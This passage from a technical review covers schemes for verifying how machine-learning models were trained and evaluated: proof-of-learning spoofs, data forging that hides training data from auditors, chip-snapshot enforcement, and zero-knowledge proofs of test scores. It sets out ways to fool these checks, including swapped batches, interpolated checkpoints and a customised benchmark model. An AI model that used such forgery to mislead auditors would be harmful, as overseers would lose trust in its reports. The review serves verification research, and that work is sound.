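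Another dispute, over how to classify the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, affects whether the scheme can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues call the attacks stochastic spoofs, meaning different but valid proofs, while Fang and colleagues call them invalid proofs that happen to pass. Zhang and colleagues are right if a proof is valid whenever every error is below δ, but Fang and colleagues are right if it must describe training that could really have happened. Under the second definition, a better verification procedure might still make the scheme secure, because nobody has yet produced a path of real training steps using little compute.

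### Why no tolerance is provably right

A fixed tolerance fails because it ignores the size of the update. An error of 0.98 may be harmless noise in an update of length 100, but it is the whole of an update of length 0.98. Fang and colleagues therefore tried a tolerance that shrinks with the update. Write g for the change between two logged checkpoints and g′ for the change that the verifier gets by re-running the steps. The verifier accepts only if:

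length of (g − g′) < α · min(length of g, length of g′)

With α = 1, this check rejects the example above because the difference between g and g′ would have to be below 0.001, but g has length 0.98 and g′ has length at most 0.001. In their experiments, the check rejected both infinitesimal updates and Attack 2. An honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

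The rule also limits how far the two changes, g and g′, can differ in direction. They form a triangle with their difference, which is the shortest side, so the angle between g and g′ is less than 60 degrees, still a wide margin. Fang and colleagues don't claim the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether an attacker could get around it.

Their theoretical results explain why a better rule is hard to find. They prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts any given share of honest steps, and a largest tolerance that keeps the share of spoofed steps accepted within any given limit. The smallest may exceed the largest, in which case no single value meets both goals. This would happen if accepting 99 per cent of honest steps required a tolerance of at least 0.9 and rejecting 99 per cent of spoofed steps required one of at most 0.5.

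Both results show only that such tolerances exist. To calculate one, the verifier would need to know how errors are distributed at each checkpoint, which depends on the prover's chips and software and on the stage of training. To calculate the upper limit, it would also need to know the distribution of spoofed steps, which the attacker can choose after studying the rule. A sufficiently accurate model of training noise might provide the error distribution, but nobody has one.

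Honest intervals also have to pass at an extremely high rate. A run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 has 780 intervals. If each honest interval passes independently with a probability of 99 per cent, the whole proof passes about once in 2,500 attempts. A verifier that checks every interval therefore has to raise the tolerance until honest intervals almost never fail, which also allows larger errors in a false proof.

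Checking fewer updates reduces the problem, but the validity of the checked updates must guarantee the validity of the rest. Fang and colleagues argue that any rule for finding such a subset must consider how updates relate to each other, whereas the top-Q rule treats each one separately. They also leave open how to find such a subset.

### Whether the final weights help to find another path

Even with a perfect tolerance, an attacker might find a genuine training path to the stolen weights with less computation than training takes, because it already knows the final weights. Fang and colleagues call this the problem of precedence, since the scheme is supposed to show who trained the model first. They define such an attacker as an algorithm that takes the data and the final weights and produces a valid proof using, on average, less than a fraction c of the average computation for an honest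 proof. Nobody has shown whether such an algorithm can exist for deep networks.

For simple models with only one best set of weights, honest training always reaches those weights, so knowing them in advance makes little difference. Deep networks have many good solutions, so an attacker has to guide training toward the target weights, because merely repeating the training will lead to a different solution.

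Fang and colleagues tried three ways of steering. The first was to choose the order of the data. They took a model with random weights, applied a training step with each example separately, and measured whether the result was closer to the stolen weights. No example brought the model closer, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training on labels from the stolen model. They conclude that reordering is unlikely to work, because a batch update is the average of the updates from its examples.

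That inference has a gap, because a batch can move the weights closer to the target even when each of its examples alone would move them farther away. For example, if the target lies 10 units to the right, one example might move the weights 0.1 to the right and 5 up, and another 0.1 to the right and 5 down. Each step alone ends about 11 units from the target, but their average ends 9.9 away. The experiment is therefore evidence that steering is difficult, but it doesn't show that no batch can do it.

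Their second attempt altered the training data to bring the model's weights closer to the stolen ones while the model continued to train on that data. The two goals conflicted, and one loss rose as the other fell. In the third, they let the attacker use a custom optimiser, which the scheme does not allow, to combine recent updates in whatever proportions led closest to the target. The distance fell steadily but was still well above zero when the attacker had used as much computation as an honest run.

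Fang and colleagues also calculated how many times an attacker would have to repeat honest training to get a run that happened to need unusually little computation. Suppose the computation needed varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the average. The probability that a run needs half the average or less is then at most 1 per cent, and the attacker needs about 110 complete runs for a two-in-three chance of getting one. This bound applies only to repeated honest training, so it doesn't limit attackers who make cleverer use of the final weights, who are the main concern.

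They believe, on this evidence, that no practical algorithm yet exists for producing valid proofs with little computation, and expect that one would come from advances in learning theory. Proof-of-learning therefore rests on a conjecture that a few attempts have failed to refute. Unlike the assumptions behind common ciphers, this conjecture has not had decades of scrutiny.

### Swapping the data in a genuine log

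A different kind of forgery, called *data forging*, starts from a real training run. The cheat here is the developer, who has every checkpoint and batch and wants to hide some of the data used. The developer keeps the checkpoints but replaces the batches containing the unwanted examples with others that produce nearly the same updates. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* introduced the idea in 2021. The paper was about machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model, for instance because privacy law requires it.

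Different batches can produce the same weight update. In the one-weight model from the first section, with w = 2 and every input equal to 1, a batch whose correct answers are 5 and 3 gives gradients of −6 and −2, which average −4. A batch whose correct answers are 4 and 4 also gives an average of −4. With η = 0.1, both batches lead to w = 2.4, so nobody can tell from the new weight alone which one the developer used.

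The 2021 attack on real models was a simple search. For each batch with an unwanted example, the developer assembles many candidate batches at random from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update lands nearest to the next checkpoint. The researchers also proved that if two datasets come from the same source, the probability that one can stand in for the other approaches 1 as batches grow, for any tolerance above zero, because the average over a very large batch depends little on which examples are in it. They concluded that a log cannot prove that a data point was not used, and that a developer could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

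They stress that this isn't an attack on proof-of-learning as Jia and colleagues designed it, since a thief does not have the original log. But it matters to a regulator who wants to use the same log to check what a model learned from. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), Kong and colleagues describe how a developer could respond when a statistical test suggests that a model trained on a certain item. The developer presents a forged log that omits the item, which they call a Proof-of-Repudiation. They report that developers can construct such logs efficiently. Publishing hashes of the batches stops a developer from swapping them afterwards, but the developer can still swap them before it publishes the hashes.

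### How well data forging works in practice

Papers on forging had mostly shown that the errors were small, without comparing them to ordinary chip noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small networks on tabular data, images and text, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and recomputed every step ten times. The next table gives the largest differences after one step for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. The distances are absolute, not fractions of d_ref.

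| How the verifier recomputes the step | Reproduction error |
|---|---|
| Same model of GPU, 32-bit numbers | about 10^−8 |
| Different model of GPU, 32-bit numbers | about 10^−7 |
| Same model of GPU, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Different model of GPU, deterministic settings | about 10^−6 |
| Training and recomputation in bfloat16 | up to 7 × 10^−5 |

When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in 32-bit training, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training but has few significant digits. A verifier that sets its tolerance by measuring reproduction error would easily catch such a forgery.

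Replacing one example in a batch is easier, because the others stay the same. In bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, the forging error was either about the size of the noise or about ten times larger. In 32-bit training, even with one example in 2,000 replaced, the error was sometimes almost 100,000 times larger than the noise. The result depended on how well the model already handled the example. Late in training, an example the model handles well contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the attacker can replace it with another that the model handles well. Early in training, an example's contribution is large, and the attacker rarely finds a good substitute. A developer that trains for many epochs has to replace the example every time it occurs, including in the early epochs.

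Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forging attacks don't deceive a well-informed verifier. This contradicts earlier claims of practical success, and the conclusions differ because they depend on how much error the verifier tolerates. Suliman and colleagues concede that this limit is hard to set. A verifier with one model of GPU might measure an error of 10^−8 and use that as the limit, then reject an honest developer who used another model and whose errors reach 10^−6. Raising the limit to accept that developer would also let some forgeries pass.

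They also asked whether a developer could forge a batch exactly. For fully connected networks, the simplest kind, they prove that two different single examples never produce the same gradient. Larger batches can. If each example has d numbers, the batch has b examples and the network's first layer has d₁ units, infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient whenever:

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

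For images of 784 pixels, batches of 32 and a first layer of 8 units, the condition holds because 25,088 > 6,528, and the researchers constructed such a batch. With 100 units, the condition holds only for batches of at least 115 images. But the altered pixels take arbitrary values, while real image files allow only 256 levels. The researchers know of no efficient way to find a solution restricted to those levels, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

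*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. It shows that, under certain conditions on the model, the volume of the set of data points whose gradients match a given one to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is a number below d that depends on the model. If d − r is 100 and ε is 0.01, the factor is 10^−100, so someone who draws data at random will practically never find a match. A forger searches deliberately, however, and the paper also argues that the points found this way will look unnatural enough for statistical tests to detect. The 2021 search used real examples from the developer's own dataset, which such tests would have no reason to flag individually, but its forgeries can be detected by their larger errors.

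This result is consistent with the 2021 theorem, which holds the tolerance fixed and lets the batch grow, while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. Researchers still disagree about which tolerance a verifier can enforce. Baluta and colleagues, whose argument both later papers discuss, would allow no error. They say every step is reproducible to the last bit with the original random seeds, software and hardware, so any error is evidence of cheating. They also proved that the existing forging methods can't produce exact matches. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that errors vanish on the same hardware with deterministic settings, but consider a zero tolerance unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have that hardware.

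None of these experiments comes near the size of a large language model, where conditions make forgery easier. Developers often train such models in bfloat16, with thousands of text passages in each batch, and a disputed document may appear only once in the run. The developer then needs to forge only that batch, and a verifier that re-runs a random 1 per cent of the steps has a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

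## Repairs to the training log (2023–2025)

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model. Researchers interested in regulation wanted to use the same log to verify a developer's claim about what data it trained a model on. A dishonest developer is a more capable cheat than a model thief, who has only the finished weights and gains nothing from a forgery that takes more computation than training. A developer that trained on forbidden data has the whole genuine log to work from, and may be willing to pay for the training twice to hide the data.

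### Snapshots on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made this claim part of a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a large language model.) A permitted run and a forbidden one use the same hardware, so inspectors have to find out what the chips computed. The plan has four parts:

1. Built-in software interrupts each AI chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it.
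2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they find, the developer must supply a transcript of training that leads to those weights.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each one. Inspectors have to see the chips in person because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the built-in software, though doing so usually leaves visible damage.

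Suppose that a developer performs twice the permitted 1.27 × 10^26 operations, with the excess carried out over 30 days. Suppose also that the world has ten million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and taking a snapshot every ten days on average. The excess would occupy about 49,000 chips, or 0.49 per cent of the total, and 95 per cent of these 49,000 would take a snapshot during that time. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have a 0.47 per cent chance of holding evidence. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding some, inspectors would need to examine about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. If the limit were the amount of computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would need to examine 2.4 million a year.

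Many older chips lack the security features the plan requires. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the software can't reliably distinguish from training.

Shavit's proposal also depends on checking the transcripts, a problem he defines but does not solve. He calls a protocol J-efficient and F-hard if the check takes at most time J, and no algorithm running in less than time F can turn a genuine transcript into a substantially different one that passes. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

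### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up the transcript problem. They define a proof of training data as a protocol with two guarantees. Write D* for the data that the developer really used and D for the data that it reports:

- If D = D*, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − e₁.
- If D ≠ D*, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − e₂, whatever transcript a cheat with any feasible amount of computation constructs.

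Both error rates, e₁ and e₂, must be far below one half. The checkpoints in the transcript divide the run into segments, and the transcript includes everything else the verifier needs to repeat a segment.

Choi and colleagues don't claim to meet this definition. Deep learning theory is too weak to prove a protocol secure against every feasible way of cheating, so they list several kinds of cheating and offer a test for each. They also accept that any check that uses much less compute than training will probably miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items.

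### A seed made from the data

In the spoofs by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker rearranged the starting weights and altered the images to suit checkpoints that it had already invented. Choi and colleagues take both choices away. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a random number r:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the data order. The number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same dataset. The verifier recomputes the starting weights and rejects the transcript if they don't match. This check replaces the statistical test of randomness.

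Changing one character of one document changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the documents. If an attacker swaps out a forbidden document after training, the new transcript therefore specifies an entirely different run. The attacker also can't tailor a batch to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they have to fix the data before they know what the weights will be at that batch. Choi and colleagues note that some data might push almost any weights in the desired direction, but they know of no way to make such data.

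An attacker could still try one seed after another until honest training ended at the target weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take far too many attempts. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100! (about 10^158) equivalent arrangements, and random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. If these arrangements lie far apart, a random seed will almost never lead close to the target. The argument fails for linear models, where every starting point leads to about the same weights, and researchers don't yet know under what conditions it holds for deep networks.

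### The memorisation test

The seed shows which run the developer should have carried out. The verifier still has to find out whether the logged checkpoints came from that run, and re-running every segment would take as much computation as training. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. A language model does slightly better on text from its most recent training than on similar text that it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an item d and a checkpoint W they measure it as:

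M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

The held-out data are the last items in the seeded order, so the developer can't choose them. Suppose that between two checkpoints the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.10, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.25 to 3.05. M, the average held-out loss minus the passage's loss, then rises by 0.10, from −0.05 to 0.05. On average, an item's M rises most at the checkpoint that ends the item's own segment.

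To test the data order, the verifier samples items from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order were false, each item would exceed the median with a probability of one half, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 would exceed it is about 0.00004.

A similar calculation estimates how much of a segment the developer skipped. By definition, a tenth of the held-out items fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Suppose that after honest training only 1 per cent of a segment's items fall that low. If the developer skips half the segment, the skipped items behave like held-out ones, and the share becomes:

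0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

The verifier divides this by 10 per cent and concludes that the developer skipped at most about 55 per cent of the segment. For the honest segment, the same calculation gives at most 10 per cent. The verifier uses these figures only to decide which segments to re-run, because a high figure doesn't prove that anything is missing. The estimate assumes that the developer chose the skipped items at random.

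### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a public family whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect appeared in all of them and was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, when the learning rate was low, the effect had become faint in the smallest Pythia model but was still clear in the largest.

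They then simulated attacks on GPT-2, with the memorisation tests mostly using only 1 per cent of the data.

| Simulated attack | What gave it away | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join | – |
| Bridging the jump with interpolated checkpoints | No memorisation where it should peak | Loss on held-out data |
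| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | The estimate of skipped data | – |
| Adding 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent of computer code, to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights | The memorisation test |

The paper presents these results as graphs rather than as detection and false-alarm rates, so a regulator can't learn from them how often the tests would flag an honest developer as cheating.

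A forger might briefly train each interpolated checkpoint on the right segment to create the expected memorisation. Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights enough to draw attention to those segments. The verifier re-runs any segments that look suspicious and a few random ones. Like the rule Fang and colleagues tried, this check measures the reproduction error relative to the size of the weight change, which exposes infinitesimal updates.

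The tests that don't re-run training require the losses on four samples per segment, each 1 per cent of the segment's size. Computing a loss takes a third as much work as a training step, so these tests add 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. Re-running even one of the 18 segments adds another 5.6 per cent. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the tests without re-running would take about four times as much computation as training GPT-3 did.

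### Small additions and other gaps

The memorisation test can't detect added data because the verifier doesn't know which items to test. If the developer spreads the addition over much of the run, re-running a few random segments will probably expose it. If the developer concentrates it in a few segments, a large addition may change the weights by a suspicious amount, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest one would escape detection. The smallest addition in their experiments, 5 per cent of a segment, was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 novels. Their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or small sets of examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. A developer might also disguise a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while, which makes the weights move less.

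The seed requires the data to exist before training on them begins. Developers can add large new datasets during a run, with a fresh seed for each, but the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, or at least check them on a secure cluster.

In the preprint, Choi and colleagues add that the verifier needs hardware capable of re-running a segment, which may be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that the prover could re-run a chosen segment itself and save more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier would then pick one of the new, shorter segments and repeat the process until it could afford to check the remainder. (*Training Witnesses*, a later scheme based on exact replay, measures itself against their tests.)

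### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, aimed to make honest training pay better than cheating, which is a weaker goal than having the verifier catch every cheat. They wanted blockchain participants to earn rewards by training models instead of solving Bitcoin's otherwise useless puzzles, and a cheat would try to collect the reward without doing the computation.

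The task fixes the learning rate and the number of epochs, which rules out the infinitesimal update attack. A seed derived from the latest block of the blockchain and the prover's identity determines the random choices. The prover publishes a hash of its weights after each stage of training. The verifier waits for these hashes before choosing random stages to check. It then obtains the weights from before and after each chosen stage and repeats the training in between. The results must match exactly. When the prover and verifier use different kinds of machine, Zhao and colleagues suggest high numerical precision and a tolerance too small to be useful to an attacker. Over a long stage, such a tolerance might also reject honest provers.

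Let R be the reward, M the cost of the full training and ρ the share of it that the prover does honestly. P(ρ) is the probability of finishing before any rival, Q(ρ) is the probability of passing the check, and γ is the fine for getting caught as a fraction of R. The prover's expected payoff is:

u(ρ) = P(ρ) · [Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))] · R − M · ∫₀^ρ P(x) dx

The integral accounts for the fact that a prover stops working, and stops paying, once a rival has won. The scheme is incentive-secure if u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1. Honest work must also be profitable, u(1) > 0, or nobody will take part.

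For example, let M = 100 and R = 200, with ten stages and no fine. Suppose competition gives P(ρ) = 1 − 0.5ρ, so an honest prover wins half the time and a prover who skips stages wins more often. Honest work then yields 0.5 · 200 − 100 · 0.75 = 25. The table compares this with the yield from skipping some stages.

| Stages skipped | Payoff if the verifier checks one | Payoff if the verifier checks two |
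|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 29 | 18 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | −10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one check, a prover does best by skipping three stages, because the time saved helps it beat its rivals. A second check makes honesty the best choice. Without rivals, one check would be enough, since skipping a stage would save 10 but lower the expected reward by 20.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the verifier repeats a share O(log E / E) of the training in a run of E epochs, or O(1/E) if provers pay a deposit about as large as the reward. Checking two one-epoch stages of a 200-epoch run means repeating 1 per cent of the training. For a large language model that sees most of its data only once, the stages would have to be much shorter than an epoch to reduce the verifier's work.

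If the scheme works and nobody cheats, however, a verifier can skip the checks and approve everything. Zhao and colleagues prove that when verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no payment rule can give both trainers and verifiers a stable reason to be honest. Their protocol therefore adds harmless deviations, called flags, to the training and pays verifiers extra for finding them.

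### Choosing between rival owners

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, returned to disputes over ownership. They thought that earlier schemes had fallen to simple tricks because they relied on intuition, so they began with a formal description of the attacker. It has the stolen weights, the training data, the code and even the random seed, but it will spend less running time than honest training takes. They make two assumptions:

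- The attacker knows no cheaper way to reach the stolen weights, unless its training code contains those weights and steers towards them.
- Finding data that produce a chosen weight change takes longer than running the training code on them, unless the code produces that change from any data.

After setting aside forgeries that existing checks would catch, Chang and colleagues divide the remaining attacks into those that manipulate the training code and those that invent training data. They tested four attacks. The first adds a loss term that pulls the model towards the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this attack as easy to spot, but Chang and colleagues point out that it is hard to spot when the prover submits its code as a finished program. The second uses infinitesimal updates, and the third interpolates checkpoints. In the fourth, the attacker starts with the stolen model,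 trains it on wrongly labelled data while pulling it towards random starting weights, and presents the checkpoints in reverse order.

*Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints without using the training data. A slightly modified version of the fourth attack defeated it. When Chang and colleagues saved checkpoints only every five epochs, the honest and forged logs scored the same on five of the properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest log, but it was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one.

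Chang and colleagues used mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, to find a more reliable difference. They prove that checkpoints from honest training reveal more about the training data than checkpoints from manipulated code, which steers training toward the stolen weights regardless of the data. The proof assumes that manipulated code produces less varied updates than honest code, a plausible assumption that already contains most of the conclusion.

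Their own scheme lets the prover keep its data private. The verifier adjusts a small set of artificial images until training on them moves the weights from one logged checkpoint to a later one. It then trains three new networks on these images and tests them on real ones. If the log is genuine, the artificial images should contain useful information about the original data, and the new networks should be more accurate. The verifier awards the model to the claimant whose networks have the highest average accuracy.

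Chang and colleagues tested the scheme with three kinds of image classifier on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each time comparing the honest log with seven forgeries. With the largest sets of artificial images, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest log always had the highest accuracy, between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. The first attack usually came closest. With fewer images, the verifier could choose the wrong claimant. On the simplest CIFAR-10 network with 100 images, the honest log's accuracy was only 0.54 times that of the best forgery. A court would have to know in advance how many images were enough. The researchers haven't tried the scheme on large language models, where they expect the verifier's workload to be a problem.

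### Three different cheats

| | Choi and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cheats | A developer hiding what it trained on | A paid trainer skipping work | A thief claiming ownership |
| What the cheat has | The genuine transcript | The data, the seed and perhaps a finished model | The final weights, data, code and seed |
| What it will spend | Any feasible amount | Whatever gives the most profit | Less than honest training |
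| What the verifier sees | Data, weights and code | Data and some of the weights | Checkpoints and code |

Choi and colleagues describe the kind of cheater a regulator faces when checking what data went into a model, which is the strongest of the three. They show that their tests detect certain attacks, but they do not prove any limit on what this cheater can do.

Chang and colleagues' scheme doesn't help this regulator, because it ranks rival claimants and this case has only one. A developer that secretly added forbidden data to a real training run would also have a mostly genuine log, from which the verifier could probably recover useful images.

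Zhao and colleagues count only the reward and the cost of computation, so their guarantee doesn't cover a developer that also benefits from the hidden data. In the example with two checks, a developer that does all the work but tampers with one stage escapes detection 80 per cent of the time. With no fine, tampering is profitable if the hidden data are worth more than a quarter of the reward. A large enough fine would deter it, but to set one the regulator would need to know roughly what the hidden data were worth to the developer.

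## Proving an evaluation result on a committed model (2021–2026)

A test score depends only on a model's final weights, so a verifier can check it without a training log. But the verifier has to know which weights produced the score. When Meta released its language model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by letting people vote between two answers to the same question. The announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog thezvi, attributes this rating to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

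LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tested version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. AINews reports that the public version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

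If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights with the score, anyone could have hashed the downloaded file and seen the mismatch. Users of a private model can't make this comparison. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a vendor that tunes a model for safety, reports the results and then serves the untuned model because it performs better. The paper calls this a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in tests than on the road. To rule it out, the vendor has to prove that the committed weights produced the score, and later that the same weights produce its answers to users.

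### From a network to a set of equations

Both proofs concern a forward pass, which is one run of the model. It is mostly matrix multiplication, with simple non-linear functions in between. The verifier knows the input x, the output y and a commitment to the weights W, and the prover has to show that y = f(x, W).

Proof systems express this computation as a circuit, a long list of equations called constraints. The prover's secret solution, called the witness, contains the weights and every intermediate result. A valid proof shows that the prover knows a witness that satisfies all the constraints.

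The equations use whole numbers and keep only remainders after division by a very large prime, so the prover first has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 256, the number 0.3 becomes 76 and 1.7 becomes 435, dropping the fractions. Their product is 33,060. This number carries the scale twice, so the prover has to divide it by 256. Arithmetic with remainders has no division that rounds down, so the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder, and the circuit checks them:

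33,060 = 129 · 256 + 36, where 0 ≤ 36 < 256

The result, 129, stands for 129/256, or about 0.504, while the exact answer is 0.51. South and colleagues say that such errors can change a model's outputs by a few per cent. A developer can measure the effect on the score before generating the proof, because running the rounded model takes little compute. A finer scale reduces the error but makes the proof slower. Allen and colleagues list proving that the rounding errors stayed within an agreed limit as an open problem. Without such a proof, the verified score applies to a rounded copy of the model, while users may be getting the original.

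### A random check of a matrix product

Checking a matrix product can take much less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to do this in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that A · B = C, with:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r, here (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

B · r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

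A · (B · r) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

C · r = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two sides are equal. If the last entry of C were 51 instead of 50, C · r would be (63, 145) and the verifier would reject C.

The prover must not know r in advance. For r = (1, 2), it could replace the first row of C with (21, 21), which also gives 63. With r = (1, 3), this false row gives 84 instead of 85. If the verifier draws each entry of r from p possible values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/p, and in modern proof systems p has dozens of digits. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes 50 million.

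Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a close relative of this check, with powers of a single random number z in place of a random vector. For z = 10, the entries of C give 19 + 22 · 10 + 43 · 100 + 50 · 1,000 = 54,539. The same number comes from A and B:

(1 + 3 · 100) · (5 + 6 · 10) + (2 + 4 · 100) · (7 + 8 · 10) = 54,539

Multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix takes about a · n · b constraints in a direct circuit, but only about a · n + n · b in this one. For 512 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that is about 19 million constraints instead of 8.6 billion.

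### Sumcheck

The verifier can't run Freivalds' check on a private model because it doesn't have the weights. Many systems therefore use sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few values.

Take the first number from the example, 63. It is a sum of two products, 1 · 17 + 2 · 23. Draw a line through the first factors, so that it has the value 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and another through the second factors:

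a(x) = 1 + x and b(x) = 17 + 6x

The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(x) = 17 + 23x + 6x². The verifier computes g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 46 and gets 63, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 282. Finally, it checks that a(5) · b(5) is also 282, which it is, since 6 · 47 = 282.

A prover who claimed 64 would have to send a different curve, because the true one doesn't add up to 64. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at the random number. The same method works for longer lists, and each round halves their length. Lists of 4,096 numbers take 12 rounds, and the verifier then needs the value of each list at only one random point.

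For a list of weights, this value comes from a polynomial commitment, which fixes a table of numbers and lets the prover later prove the table's value at any one point without revealing the rest. An ordinary hash alone doesn't allow such a proof.

The proof goes through the network from the last layer to the first. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about that layer's weights and a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. When no layers remain, the verifier checks the claim about the test question directly and checks the claims about the weights against the commitment.

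### Lookup tables

Non-linear functions don't fit easily into such equations. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table, instead of computing the function inside the circuit.

Take a table for the inputs from −2 to 2, with the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each pair into a single number, input + 10 · output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22. If the network used the pair (−1, 0) twice and (2, 2) once, its list is −1, −1, 22. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and the prover shows that two sums of fractions are equal:

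1/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 + 22) = 2/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 + 22)

The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the network used it. A false pair such as (−1, 3) would add 1/34 on the left. No table entry produces that fraction, so the sums would differ for almost any random choices.

Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, needs exponentials over a much wider range. Systems split the exponent into digits, as in e^−345 = e^−300 · e^−40 · e^−5, so three tables of ten entries replace one table of a thousand.

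### From image classifiers to language models

Early systems each covered one type of network. zkCNN (2021) introduced special protocols for convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers. ZKML (2024) is a compiler that translates models written in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, into circuits. It covers more types of network, but Allen and colleagues note that such general tools lose speed unless they have special components for the layers that need the most computation. zkLLM (2024) used lookups and a dedicated proof for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, to prove complete forward passes of language models. zkGPT (2025) merged constraints to reduce their number. Wang splits large matrices into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs step by step. He says his framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

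Proving is still far slower than running a model. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which proving takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the model and needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory even for models of moderate size. Allen and colleagues add that long inputs remain difficult.

### A published score with proofs attached

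South and colleagues used these methods to build a complete system for proving test results. It relies on ezkl, a toolkit that some of them develop, and works as follows:

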